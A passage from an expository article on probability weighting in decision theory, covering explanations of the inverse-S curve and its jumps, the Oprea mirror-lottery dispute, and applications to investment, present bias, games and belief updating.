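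The inverse S also persists among people who understand the task. Data Colada reports a reanalysis of an experiment that described riskless payments in the same complicated way as lotteries. Participants seemed to value these payments as if they were risky, but three quarters of them had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The rest priced the riskless payments at their expected value and the lotteries in line with prospect theory.

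## Explanations of the shape

Most explanations of the inverse S address why people respond too weakly to differences between intermediate probabilities. This does not require the weighting function to jump at zero or one. A jump requires an abrupt change when an outcome becomes possible or certain, such as a change in a feeling, a doubt or the difficulty of the task. Otherwise the function can be very steep at its ends but remains continuous.

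### Impossibility and certainty as reference points

The oldest explanation, *diminishing sensitivity*, comes from the psychology of perception. People notice a given change less the further it is from their reference level. For example, they can tell a 3-degree change in room temperature from a 6-degree change more easily than a 13-degree change from a 16-degree change. Kahneman and Tversky applied this principle to money and later to probability, which has two natural reference points, impossibility and certainty. An increase from 20% to 25% therefore has less impact than an increase from 0% to 5% or from 95% to 100%.

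To express this idea as a formula, suppose that the felt distance of a probability p from impossibility is p^g and its felt distance from certainty is (1 − p)^g, with g below 1. The decision weight is the distance from impossibility divided by the sum of the two distances. Multiplying the distance from impossibility by a factor δ wherever it appears lets one reference point matter more than the other. This gives the log-odds formula with exponent g, which is steep at both ends but has no jumps. With Tversky and Fox's estimates, g = 0.69 and δ = 0.77, the first percentage point of probability adds 0.031 to the weight, the second adds 0.019 and the twenty-first adds 0.008.

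A straight line with jumps at zero and one fits diminishing sensitivity badly, because it implies that people respond to a change from 20 to 21% as strongly as to a change from 1 to 2%. If careful measurements between 1 and 30% fell on a straight line, they would count against diminishing sensitivity. In the Paris experiment, a line fitted most students' weights for gains better than a curve did, but the experiment included no probabilities between 5 and 25%, so it provides little evidence about diminishing sensitivity.

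Diminishing sensitivity also does not by itself explain why Wang's students showed an inverse S when they compared lotteries with sure amounts but not when they compared lotteries with each other, because the probability scale has the same two ends in both tasks. It can explain the difference only if we also assume that certainty serves as a reference point mainly when a sure amount is on offer.

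### Hope and fear

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to risks often differ from their own assessments of those risks. If feelings depend on whether an outcome is possible, and hardly on how likely it is, they produce true discontinuities at probabilities zero and one. Hope adds a fixed amount to a lottery's value whenever a prize is possible, and fear subtracts a fixed amount whenever a bad outcome is possible. If the rest of the valuation follows expected utility, the person has a neo-additive weighting function in which λ measures hope and γ measures fear.

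Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, reasoned that the weighting function should bend more for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. They asked people to choose between 50 dollars and the opportunity to meet and kiss their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money. When people had a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 65% chose the kiss. A weighting function that is the same for both prizes cannot explain this reversal, because w(0.01) multiplies both utilities and cancels out.

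In another of their experiments, people stated how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. These are the median answers, in dollars:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 20 dollars | 1 | 18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | 7 | 10 |

For the loss of money, the answers imply an average slope of 0.87 between 1 and 99%. The slope for the shock depends on what people would pay to avoid a shock that was sure to happen, which must be at least 10 dollars. The slope is therefore at most 0.31, and at 10 dollars a straight line through the two answers gives a weight of about 0.70 at probability zero. If the weighting function does jump at the endpoints, the size of the jumps depends on the outcome, and an estimate from money lotteries does not apply to shocks or kisses.

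These shocks were imagined, but *A shocking experiment* (2007) reports choices between lotteries over real ones. The estimated parameters of Tversky and Kahneman's formula were similar to those from earlier studies of monetary losses, which is hard to reconcile with the emotional account. People who have felt the shock may also find it easier to say how bad it is, which would fit the explanation of the earlier results in *Valuing Money and Things*. That paper attributes them to the form of the outcomes. A person can multiply 20 dollars by 1% and get at least a rough value, but cannot do this with a kiss. Experiments with dull prizes that have no price would separate the two explanations. If people respond to the probability of winning such a prize as weakly as they do for a kiss, emotion isn't needed to explain the pattern.

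### Doubt about the stated probability

W. Kip Viscusi proposed *prospective reference theory* in 1989. In this theory, people treat the probabilities that an experimenter states as imperfect information. Before reading them, a person considers all n outcomes of a lottery equally likely. She then averages this starting point with the stated probability p:

perceived probability = sp + (1 − s)/n.

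This is how a Bayesian would combine two pieces of evidence. If she gives the starting point the weight of 3 observations and the stated probability the weight of 10, then s = 10/13, or about 0.77. Viscusi leaves probabilities of zero and one unchanged, so for a lottery with two outcomes the weighting function is a straight line with a jump of (1 − s)/2 at each end, or about 0.115 in this example.

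The jumps come entirely from the exception for zero and one. Without it, even an impossible outcome would have a perceived probability of 0.115. The exception is plausible if people trust statements of certainty more than numbers. Someone may doubt that exactly 99 of 100 balls in an urn win, yet have no doubt about a payment the experimenter describes as sure.

The theory can explain the Allais choices. If s = 0.77 and a million has between 65% and 96% of the utility of 5 million, a person chooses the sure million but also prefers the 10% chance of 5 million to the 11% chance of a million.

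If the jumps at zero and one are equal, the crossing point is one half, which is higher than most estimates. Concave utility could account for the difference. For example, if utility is x^0.8 and both jumps are 0.115, a researcher who assumes linear utility will estimate a jump of 0.07 at zero and 0.14 at one.

With three or more outcomes, the theory differs from the neo-additive model because the middle outcomes also receive a share of the starting point. The problem with stochastic dominance therefore returns. With linear utility, a 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth 19.20 dollars. If half of the winning cases pay 99 dollars instead, the lottery is worse, but its value rises to 22.92 dollars because it now has three outcomes.

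But weights that ignore rank are what Bernheim and Sprenger found. With linear utility and s = 0.77, Viscusi's formula comes close to the average reductions in the 18-dollar payoff that made up for a 5-dollar increase in another payoff:

| Chance of the payoff that falls | Expected utility | Viscusi's formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15.00 | $10.01 | $9.02 to $9.28 |
| 30% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.31 to $4.34 |
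| 60% | $2.50 | $2.86 | $2.56 to $2.63 |

A tendency to give answers near the middle of the list could produce similar numbers, so this is only modest support.

If doubt causes the jumps, they should shrink when people have better reasons to trust the probabilities. An experimenter could test this by letting participants fill the urn themselves. If the jumps stayed the same size, that would count against the theory. Tversky and Fox's results for chance already make the theory somewhat doubtful, since participants knew what the urn contained.

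### Uncertainty about one's own valuation

People can believe a stated probability completely and still not know what a lottery is worth to them. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model someone who has a *default*, the answer she would give without thinking, and who forms a noisy impression of her true valuation by thinking about it. Her answer is a weighted average of the two. If d is the default as a share of the prize and utility is linear, her average answer for a chance p of winning, also as a share of the prize, is

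sp + (1 − s)d.

More noise lowers s, so the answers depend less on p and more on d. With s = 0.77 and d = 0.30, the line has gaps of 0.07 and 0.16 at its ends, the same as Tversky and Fox's medians. The model doesn't explain why the default d is 0.30, only that it has to be somewhere in the middle. Occasional random answers with an average of d would produce the same line.

A prize that is certain or impossible requires no thought, so there should be no noise at p = 0 or p = 1. Enke and Graeber found that people are less uncertain about their valuations when the probability is close to zero or one, and they use this to explain why the observed relationship is curved. The weighting function jumps at the endpoints only if the noise disappears all at once. If the noise fades gradually, the bend may be slight. For example, if 1 − s equals 0.92p(1 − p), it is 0.23 at a probability of one half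 and zero at both ends, but a 5% chance has a weight of only 0.061. A pronounced inverse S requires uncertainty to stay high until the probability is close to zero or one and then fall quickly.

To measure this uncertainty, Enke and Graeber recruited 500 people online. Each person valued six lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%. After each valuation, they said how certain they were that the amount they had stated was within 50 cents of what the lottery was really worth to them. They expressed some uncertainty about more than 80% of their valuations. The more uncertain they were, the less their valuations depended on the probability. When they were completely certain, the median valuation showed almost no probability weighting.

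Enke and Graeber also made the lotteries harder to evaluate, by showing some participants probabilities written as algebraic expressions and giving others lotteries with several stages. Both changes made people less certain and their valuations less sensitive to probability. This is a problem for any theory in which w is a fixed taste, because the chance of winning was the same in the easy and hard versions. According to an earlier version of the article, Enke and Graeber also ran experiments that changed where the default was. If the model is right, this should move the point at which people switch from overvaluing to undervaluing lotteries.

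Among people who felt certain of their answers, the jumps also seem to disappear. If their median weight at 1% is close to 0.01, there is little room for a jump at zero. But people who calculate the expected value and report it will feel certain because they have a rule. Their results do not prove that everyone else would follow the same rule if they felt more certain. Someone may have a real taste for long shots and still be unsure how much a particular one is worth.

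Low confidence does not always reflect noise. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that people often report it because they are unsure whether their choice will turn out well, or because they like both options about equally. Less confident participants responded more strongly to changes in risky options, and less strongly only when the options involved no risk. The difference from other findings may be partly because participants mostly chose between options instead of stating valuations, but it shows that the link between uncertainty and insensitivity does not hold for every kind of risky decision.

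### Noise on a log-odds scale

In other models, the noise affects how people represent the probability itself. Whether this leads to jumps depends on the scale on which they represent it. Suppose a person codes a probability as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with random error, and combines this signal with an expectation about the probabilities she usually meets. If both the error and the expectation follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the log-odds is on average

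g × (log-odds of p) + (1 − g) × (expected log-odds),

where g is the variance of the probabilities she expects, on the log-odds scale, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Converting the estimate back into a probability gives the log-odds curve again. Tversky and Fox's curve results if the error has 45% of the variance of the expected probabilities and the expectation is centred on a probability of 0.30.

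This mechanism also shrinks probabilities towards a default, but it produces no jumps. As p approaches zero, its log-odds fall without limit. Shrinking them by a fixed proportion slows the fall but doesn't stop it, so the weight still approaches zero. A one-in-a-thousand chance has a weight of 0.0065 on this curve, compared with 0.071 on the line with the usual jumps.

A jump appears if the internal scale has a lowest value, so that a person represents all probabilities below some limit in the same way. But a jump of 0.07 would require a limit of about 3.3%, and the person would then find a 1% chance of a prize as good as a 3% chance.

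If training halves the variance of the error, g rises from 0.69 to 0.82 and the weight of a 5% chance falls from 0.092 to 0.072. The crossing point stays at 0.30 because it depends only on which probabilities the person expects, so it should move if an experiment uses mostly very small or very large probabilities and participants learn to expect them. This explanation would be weakened if the crossing point never moved, or if the weight stayed well above zero however small the probability became.

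A theoretical result also supports the log-odds scale. In *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) call a distortion of beliefs *coherent* if a person ends up with the same beliefs whether she distorts the probabilities before or after learning that some outcomes are impossible. They consider continuous distortions that give probability zero only to impossible outcomes, and prove that such a distortion is coherent only if it raises each probability to the same power, multiplies it by a fixed factor for that outcome, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two outcomes, this is the log-odds formula.

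Viscusi's formula fails this test. Suppose three horses have a 1%, 9% and 90% chance of winning, and the favourite then drops out. With s = 0.77, a person who distorted the three probabilities before hearing the news gives the first horse a 37% chance against the second. If she hears the news first, she starts from the correct 10% and distorts it to 19%. She could therefore accept or refuse the same bet depending on when she heard the news. Coherence is a consistency requirement, however, and people with an inverse S may violate it.

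### The same pattern without risk

If the inverse S comes from the difficulty of the task, it should also appear in difficult tasks that involve no risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes each contained 25 dollars and 90 were empty. If the computer opens one box at random and pays what is in it, the set is a lottery with a 10% chance of 25 dollars. If it opens all the boxes and pays the total divided by 100, the set is a certain payment of 2.50 dollars. Oprea calls the second version the *mirror* of the lottery. Valuing the mirror at anything other than 2.50 dollars is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

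In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors, in random order. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. They valued the mirrors in the same fourfold pattern, on average 97% as strongly. Participants who deviated more in one task also deviated more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of the participants showed the usual pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

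The criticism mentioned in the previous section comes from Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They attribute the match to participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. Some probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries, and others may have answered carelessly. Data Colada reports that 21% of participants in Oprea's data valued a smaller chance of a prize more highly than a larger one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the figure was 12.4%. In a revision of the comment, which Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics add that careless answers can also produce the correlation, since people who are careless with lotteries are likely to be careless with mirrors.

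Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed significantly from the correct amounts in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation remained similarly strong. About three quarters of all wrong valuations went in that direction. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach people the rules and seem to have done so. Error rates for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 12% of the errors were both made on the last question and consistent with confusing mirrors with lotteries.

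The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct value of the 10% mirror is 2.50 dollars on a list that runs from 0 to 25, so a person who answers at random will overvalue it nine times out of ten. Across the eight tasks that make up the fourfold pattern, about 83% of random answers would go in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Oprea counts careless answers as one response to complexity, while the critics call them measurement error, so part of the dispute is about terminology. The rest is about whether careless answers were as common in earlier experiments, and the low rate of inconsistent valuations in those experiments suggests that they were not.

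Direct choices between two options avoid the problem, because random answers then pull the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Two experiments with such choices had conflicting results. According to Oprea, an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, one by George Wu found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but treated the mirrors of both alike.

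Bernheim and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence, with more than 4,000 participants. They emphasised the absence of risk in some versions and checked whether people understood each task. Among people who were not confused, the common-ratio effect was strong for lotteries but much weaker for riskless payments, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain it. Comprehension checks have limits, however, because many participants who passed them still made mistakes in the riskless tasks.

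Better understanding thus appears to reduce the inverse S without removing it. In Oprea's data, the median valuation of a 10% chance of 25 dollars was much lower among participants who made no errors than among those who made many, but it was still above the expected value of 2.50 dollars. Enke and Graeber's most certain participants, however, showed almost no weighting. The two groups may differ because Oprea's error-free participants understood the lottery's rules but could still be unsure what it was worth to them.

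None of this shows whether the remaining pattern includes jumps, because Oprea used no probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Complexity could in principle produce jumps, because 100 boxes that all contain 25 dollars are trivial to value, while a set with one empty box requires some thought. Experimenters could test this by asking people to value the mirror with 99 full boxes, which is worth 24.75 dollars. With the usual jumps, people would value the corresponding lottery at about 20.80 dollars. If people who understand the task value both at about 21 dollars, the upper jump is a response to complexity. If they value only the lottery that low, it is a response to risk.

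In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) argues that probability weighting would not be refuted even if people valued lotteries and mirrors identically. Kahneman and Tversky derived the weighting from general principles of perception that also apply without risk, and wrote in 1979 that it must lead to unacceptable choices. On this view, complexity is one cause of probability weighting, not an alternative to it. Oprea likewise says that complexity only partly explains the patterns of prospect theory. The cause still matters for anyone who wants to help people choose, because they need a clearer description of the options if the weighting is a mistake, but not if it reflects a taste for long shots.

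### A correction for other errors

Florian Herold and Nick Netzer argue that distorted weights can improve decisions if people also misjudge payoffs. Suppose a person can take a gamble that wins x dollars with probability p and otherwise loses y dollars. She does best in the long run by accepting whenever px is larger than (1 − p)y. But if she values a gain of x at x^a and a loss of y at −y^a, with a below 1, large amounts count for too little. If she weighted probabilities correctly, she would then turn down many good gambles that offer a small chance of a large gain.

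If she uses the same weighting function for gains and losses, she accepts whenever w(p)x^a is larger than w(1 − p)y^a. This leads to the right decision every time if

w(p) / w(1 − p) = (p / (1 − p))^a.

The log-odds curve with g = a and δ = 1 satisfies this condition. For example, a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 100 dollars and a 90% chance of losing 10 is worth 1 dollar on average. With a = 0.69 and correct probabilities, the gain counts for 2.4 and the loss for 4.4, so she refuses. With the corrective weights, the gain counts for 4.3 and the loss for 4.0, so she accepts. Training her to use correct probabilities would make her decisions worse unless it also changed how she values money.

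The correction is a smooth curve with steep ends. It has no jumps, because even someone who undervalues large gains should give very little weight to a very small chance of a moderate gain.

The size of the correction does not match the usual estimates. Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for utility is 0.88, which implies a weight of only 0.07 for a 5% chance, about half what their curve gives. Most estimates come from lotteries in which people compare a chance of a gain with a sure gain, and the shape is also wrong for these. The best correction there is w(p) = p^a, which lies above the diagonal everywhere. With a = 0.69, it gives a weight of 0.13 to a 5% chance, as Tversky and Kahneman's curve does, but 0.97 to a 95% chance, where their curve gives 0.79. Herold and Netzer's argument is consistent with this only if people apply one weighting function to all their decisions, including those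 for which it is a poor correction.

The argument also implies that people with more strongly curved utility have a more strongly bent weighting function, and that people with linear utility weight probabilities correctly. If experiments that measure utility and probability weighting in the same people found no such relationship, there would be little reason to regard one distortion as a remedy for the other.

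## Consequences for investment, choice over time and games

The size of a jump matters most when a decision changes which outcome is best or worst, or turns certainty into uncertainty. Buying a first share and waiting for a promised reward both do this. In games, a jump gives weight even to moves that a player does not expect the opponent to make.

### Prices at which an investor stays out

Suppose a share will be worth between 60 and 160 dollars in a year, with an expected value of 105 dollars, and that bonds pay no interest. An investor with linear utility and the usual jumps (λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16, s = 0.77) owns no shares. If she buys one, her worst outcome is 60 and her best is 160, so she values the share at 0.16 × 60 + 0.07 × 160 + 0.77 × 105 = 101.65 dollars.

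She can also sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it now and buying it back in a year. A share price of 160 is then her worst outcome and 60 her best, so the weights on these two prices swap. The obligation to return the share costs her 0.16 × 160 + 0.07 × 60 + 0.77 × 105 = 110.65 dollars. She therefore buys at prices below 101.65, sells short at prices above 110.65, and does neither in between.

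If the lowest value is L, the highest is H and the expected value is E, she

- buys if the price is below γL + λH + sE
- sells short if the price is above γH + λL + sE.

The two limits differ by (γ − λ)(H − L), so she has a reason to take no position only if γ is larger than λ. If λ is larger, the order of the limits reverses, and at prices between them she prefers either position to none.

A smooth weighting function can also produce a range like this, but if the function jumps at probabilities zero and one, the width of the range does not depend on how likely the extreme values are. If the chances of 60 and 160 dollars shrink to one in a million each and the expected value stays at 105, the range is still 9 dollars wide.

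The range applies only to the first share. Once she owns several, buying another or selling one does not change which share price is worst for her, so she values a share at 101.65 dollars in either case. The jumps can therefore explain why people stay out of the stock market, but not why shareholders trade too little. Other risks do not remove the range, as long as the share could still reach its lowest or highest value however those risks turn out.

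### The price of a share

Chateauneuf and colleagues study a market in which one representative investor has to hold all the shares. If her utility is linear and a dollar in bonds grows to R dollars, the share price is

[E − γ(E − L) + λ(H − E)] / R.

In the example this is 101.65 dollars, so the share has an expected return of 3.3% while bonds return nothing. The extra return on shares is the *equity premium*, which in real markets has been larger than ordinary risk aversion seems to explain.

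The formula gives a positive premium exactly when

(E − L) / (H − L) > λ / (λ + γ).

The right side is the probability at which the weighting function crosses the diagonal, about 0.30 here. The expected value of the share in the example lies 45% of the way from its lowest value to its highest, which is above this threshold, so the investor demands a premium. A start-up that will probably fail but could make a fortune has an expected value close to the bottom of its range, and she pays more than that for it. Chateauneuf and colleagues use the two jumps to explain why investors demand high returns on ordinary shares but also buy risky start-ups.

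As with lottery tickets, the jumps exaggerate the second effect. A start-up's share that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 1% and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 10 dollars, but the formula prices it at 77.70 dollars when bonds pay no interest. Concave utility lowers this price.

A more basic difficulty is that an analyst has to decide what the best and worst possible values are. If the analyst adds a one-in-a-million chance that the ordinary share becomes worthless, its price falls by about 9.60 dollars, although its expected value hardly changes. Many standard models of share prices put no upper limit on the price, so without bounded utility the lower jump makes the share's value infinite, as it does for the St. Petersburg lottery. Even with bounded utility, the price depends on extremes that may not appear in past data.

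### Plans that investors abandon

The jumps also reward plans that limit the worst outcome while leaving room for a better best one. Suppose a person can toss a fair coin once or twice, and each toss wins 11 dollars or loses 10. With linear utility and the usual jumps, her possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Possible totals | Expected value | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once | −10, 11 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
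| Toss twice | −20, 1, 22 | 1.00 | −0.89 |
| Stop after a win, continue after a loss | −20, 1, 11 | 0.75 | −1.85 |
| Stop after a loss, continue after a win | −10, 1, 22 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Only the last plan is better than not playing. But if she wins the first toss, she faces a single toss, which she values at −0.45, so she wants to stop. Someone who can commit herself in advance carries out the plan. A naive person starts with the same plan and abandons it after a win. A sophisticated person who cannot commit herself foresees that she will stop after one toss whether she wins or loses, so she does not play.

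*Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* (*Management Science*) finds a similar pattern for investors who trade a stock and a risk-free asset until a fixed date. The investor who can commit to a plan follows a *loss-exit* strategy, selling after losses, which gives her final wealth a long upper tail. The sophisticated investor is less willing to enter the market than the other two.

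The paper also derives prices for a market with a single representative investor. If she can commit to her plan, stock returns tend to reverse over time, and the initial stock price is lower than with a naive or sophisticated investor. Jumps can produce these results, but loss-exit plans are not evidence of jumps, because smooth weighting functions can also favour a long upper tail and lead investors to break their plans.

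Zimper (2011), in *Asset pricing in a Lucas fruit-tree economy*, also drops the requirement that people stick to their plans. Investors in this model can therefore respond to ambiguity about dividends in more ways than in earlier models that kept the requirement.

### Why the present is special

Some people prefer 100 dollars today to 105 in two weeks, but prefer 105 dollars in 22 weeks to 100 in 20. This is *present bias*. The usual formula for it, *quasi-hyperbolic* or beta-delta discounting, values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on as

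u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …],

where δ discounts each further period and a β below 1 discounts the whole future relative to the present.

In 2008 Yoram Halevy proposed that the present is special because only the present is certain. A person may die before a reward arrives, or someone may break a promise. Let r be the constant risk in each period that the stream ends, so that consumption in period t arrives with probability (1 − r)ᵗ. If utility is positive, a longer stream is always better, and (1 − r)ᵗ is the probability of doing at least as well as a stream that lasts until period t. Rank-dependent utility applies w to this probability. With an ordinary discount factor d, the value is

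u(c₀) + w(1 − r)d u(c₁) + w((1 − r)²)d² u(c₂) + ….

If λ = 0, then w(p) = (1 − γ)p for every p below one, and the value becomes

u(c₀) + (1 − γ)[(1 − r)d u(c₁) + (1 − r)²d² u(c₂) + …].

This is the beta-delta formula with β = 1 − γ and δ = (1 − r)d. An upper jump of 0.16 implies a β of 0.84.

Suppose the weekly risk is 0.5%, utility is linear and the person has no other reason to be impatient (d = 1). She values 105 dollars in two weeks at 0.84 × 0.995² × 105 = 87.32 dollars, so she takes 100 dollars today. When the choice is between 100 dollars in 20 weeks and 105 dollars in 22 weeks, the factor 0.84 applies to both amounts and cancels out. She then prefers to wait for the 105 dollars, because 0.995² × 105 = 103.95, which is more than 100. But if she can choose again after 20 weeks, she will take the 100 dollars.

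Her bias hardly depends on the size of the risk. If the weekly risk falls to one in a million, the 105 dollars are still worth only 88.20 to her. With Prelec's curve (exponent 0.65), they are worth 99.86 dollars at a weekly risk of 0.5%, so she narrowly prefers the 100. At one in a million, they are worth 104.98. A smooth curve can therefore produce present bias too, but only if people think waiting carries a noticeable risk.

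Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, prove that the link also runs from time to risk. When single rewards can arrive at any moment and face a constant risk of loss, a person shows present bias if and only if she shows the certainty effect, and she switches between future dates if and only if she shows the common-ratio effect among uncertain prizes. The upper jump alone produces present bias but no switching between future dates. A positive lower jump adds such switching, and discounting then no longer follows the beta-delta formula exactly.

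Chakraborty and colleagues correct the earlier theory for consumption in separate periods. To imply the certainty effect, present bias must hold for delays of every length, but the usual definition compares only delays of one period.

### Evidence on immediacy and certainty

If certainty makes the present special, present bias should weaken when immediate rewards are also uncertain. In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma asked separate groups to choose between a hypothetical sum and a sum 10% larger that would arrive four weeks later. This table shows the percentage who chose the smaller, earlier sum:

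| Chance of payment | Now, or in 4 weeks | In 26 weeks, or in 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82 | 37 | 45 |
| 90% | 54 | 25 | 29 |
| 50% | 39 | 33 | 6 |

A preference for immediate payment that is unrelated to risk cannot explain the change in the first column, because both options in each choice had the same stated chance of payment. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman later confirmed the result and found that delaying sure outcomes almost eliminates the certainty effect.

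With a pure jump at one, a 10% risk of non-payment should remove the present bias completely, but a difference of 29 points remained. A curve that is steep near one predicts a more gradual decline.

Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, used real work instead of hypothetical money. Online workers divided 360 counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, and the analysis includes the 180 who completed all sessions. Present-biased workers put off more of the tasks when the first workday arrives. The estimates of β depended strongly on the chance that a choice made that day would count:

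| Chance that the choice counts | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 |
| 20% | 0.775 |
| 50% | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.281 |

Certainty clearly goes with stronger present bias here, but the estimates do not jump there. Most of the change comes between 20 and 50%, and the last two estimates do not differ significantly. If a jump in probability weighting at one were the only cause, β would be 1 in the first three rows. Workers with a 50% chance, unlike those with lower chances, also knew in advance which exchange rate between earlier and later tasks would apply. Knowing this may have mattered more than the probability itself.

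Work is also a cost, so the theory needs adjusting. If one weighting function covers all outcomes, escaping future work is the best outcome, and the lower jump gives it extra weight. β is then close to 1 − λ, or 0.93 with the usual jumps. With a separate weighting function for losses and an upper jump of 0.16, β is close to 0.84. Both values are far above 0.281.

### Games with neo-additive beliefs

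In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and all players have correct beliefs about each other. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, propose an *equilibrium under ambiguity*, in which players can be unsure about their beliefs and respond with optimism or pessimism. A player with neo-additive beliefs values each action by applying the usual formula to its payoffs, using a probability measure over the opponent's actions. In equilibrium, this measure gives positive probability only to the opponent's best responses. But the best and worst payoffs in the formula can come from any action the opponent could take, including those with probability zero.

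The *traveller's dilemma* shows how much this can matter. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The lower claimant also gets a reward of R cents, and the other pays a penalty of R. Equal claims bring no reward or penalty. For any R above one cent, a player gains by undercutting the other by a cent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

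Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this in 2001. When R was 180 cents, about 80% of players made the lowest claim. When R was 5 cents, about the same share claimed the maximum or close to it, and the average claim was 280 cents.

Suppose a player with linear utility believes that the other will claim 180. If she also claims 180, her worst and expected payoffs are both 180, and her best is 180 + R. If she claims 299, her worst and expected payoffs are both 180 − R, but her best is 299 + R. The higher claim is better if

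119λ > (1 − λ)R.

With λ = 0.07, the higher claim is worthwhile for any R below about 9 cents. The Nash equilibrium therefore holds when R is 180 but not when it is 5. Without the lower jump (λ = 0), no reward is small enough to make the higher claim worthwhile.

With R = 5 and the usual jumps, players in an equilibrium under ambiguity spread their claims between about 275 and 299 cents. The predicted average claim is about 283, close to the observed 280. But the predicted distribution is wrong. It has most claims near the bottom of this range and only about 6% above 295.

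*Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2007) applies this approach to several of Goeree and Holt's games. In each, Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour well until the experimenters change a payoff that should not matter. Goeree and Holt thought that players respond to total payoffs as well as to marginal gains and losses. Optimism and pessimism can produce this response because they give direct weight to the extreme payoffs.

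Another of these games is a version of matching pennies. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player gets 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 otherwise, and the second gets 40 when the first gets 80 and 80 when the first gets 40. If the first player's payoff for Top-Left rises to 320, that player still chooses Top half the time in Nash equilibrium, because only an even split keeps the second player indifferent between Left and Right. In the experiment, 96% chose Top when the payoff was 320, and 8% did when it was 44.

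With a payoff of 320, Top's best result exceeds Bottom's by 240 cents, which adds 240λ to Top's value. Even if the first player is sure that the other will choose Right, choosing Top loses only 40s in expected payoff. Top is therefore better whatever the player believes if λ is more than a sixth of s. With γ = 0.16, the lower jump must be above 0.12. The usual 0.07 is too small, but Tversky and Fox's lower indices for sport, share prices and the weather ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, and an opponent's choice is also an event without a known probability. A lower jump above 0.12 also makes Bottom better when the payoff is 44.

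Choosing λ after seeing the results makes for a weak test. A stronger test would measure each player's jumps through bets on what opponents will do, then use those jumps to predict that player's moves.

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, find that pessimism raises prices when firms choose quantities and lowers them when firms choose prices. A pessimistic firm that chooses its quantity gives extra weight to the possibility that its rivals will produce a lot, so it produces less. If it chooses its price instead, it worries that its rivals will undercut it, so it lowers its own price.

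### How jumps grow after unexpected news

When a person learns that an event E has occurred, she has to revise her beliefs. Eichberger and colleagues use a condition that links her choices before and after the news. Suppose that after learning E she finds a bet exactly as good as a sure amount x. Before the news, she must then be indifferent between x for certain and an act that gives her the bet if E occurs and x if it does not.

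For example, let the bet pay 100 dollars if A occurs and nothing otherwise, and let utility be linear. With a neo-additive capacity, the act has a best outcome of 100 and a worst outcome of 0. Her indifference before the news therefore means that

x = 100λ + s[100π(A and E) + x(1 − π(E))].

Solving for x and dividing by 100 gives the new capacity of A,

[λ + sπ(A and E)] / [λ + γ + sπ(E)].

This is again neo-additive. The probability measure follows Bayes' rule, and both jumps are divided by λ + γ + sπ(E). Since this number is below one whenever E has a probability below one, the jumps grow, and they grow most when E was unlikely:

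| Probability of the event | New λ | New γ | New s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

The jumps grow because the best and worst outcomes had their full extra weight before the news, while the rest of her valuation depended on the probability of E. She becomes less sensitive to probability, but the balance between her optimism and pessimism doesn't change because the ratio of λ to γ stays the same.

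Suppose the investor in the first example receives news that had a probability of 10%. If the share's lowest and highest values stay the same, the range of prices at which the investor neither buys nor sells short widens from 9 to about 29 dollars. A surprise could keep new investors out of a market in this way. The rule also applies when an opponent makes a move that had probability zero, provided that the player did not treat it as impossible. Bayes' rule is undefined in that case, but under this rule the player uses the Hurwicz criterion and considers only the best and worst payoffs.

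Eichberger and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the link between choices before and after the news holds for all acts only if the capacity is neo-additive or belongs to their slightly more general class. Requiring people to keep to every plan after the news would force their beliefs to be additive, which would rule out the jumps.

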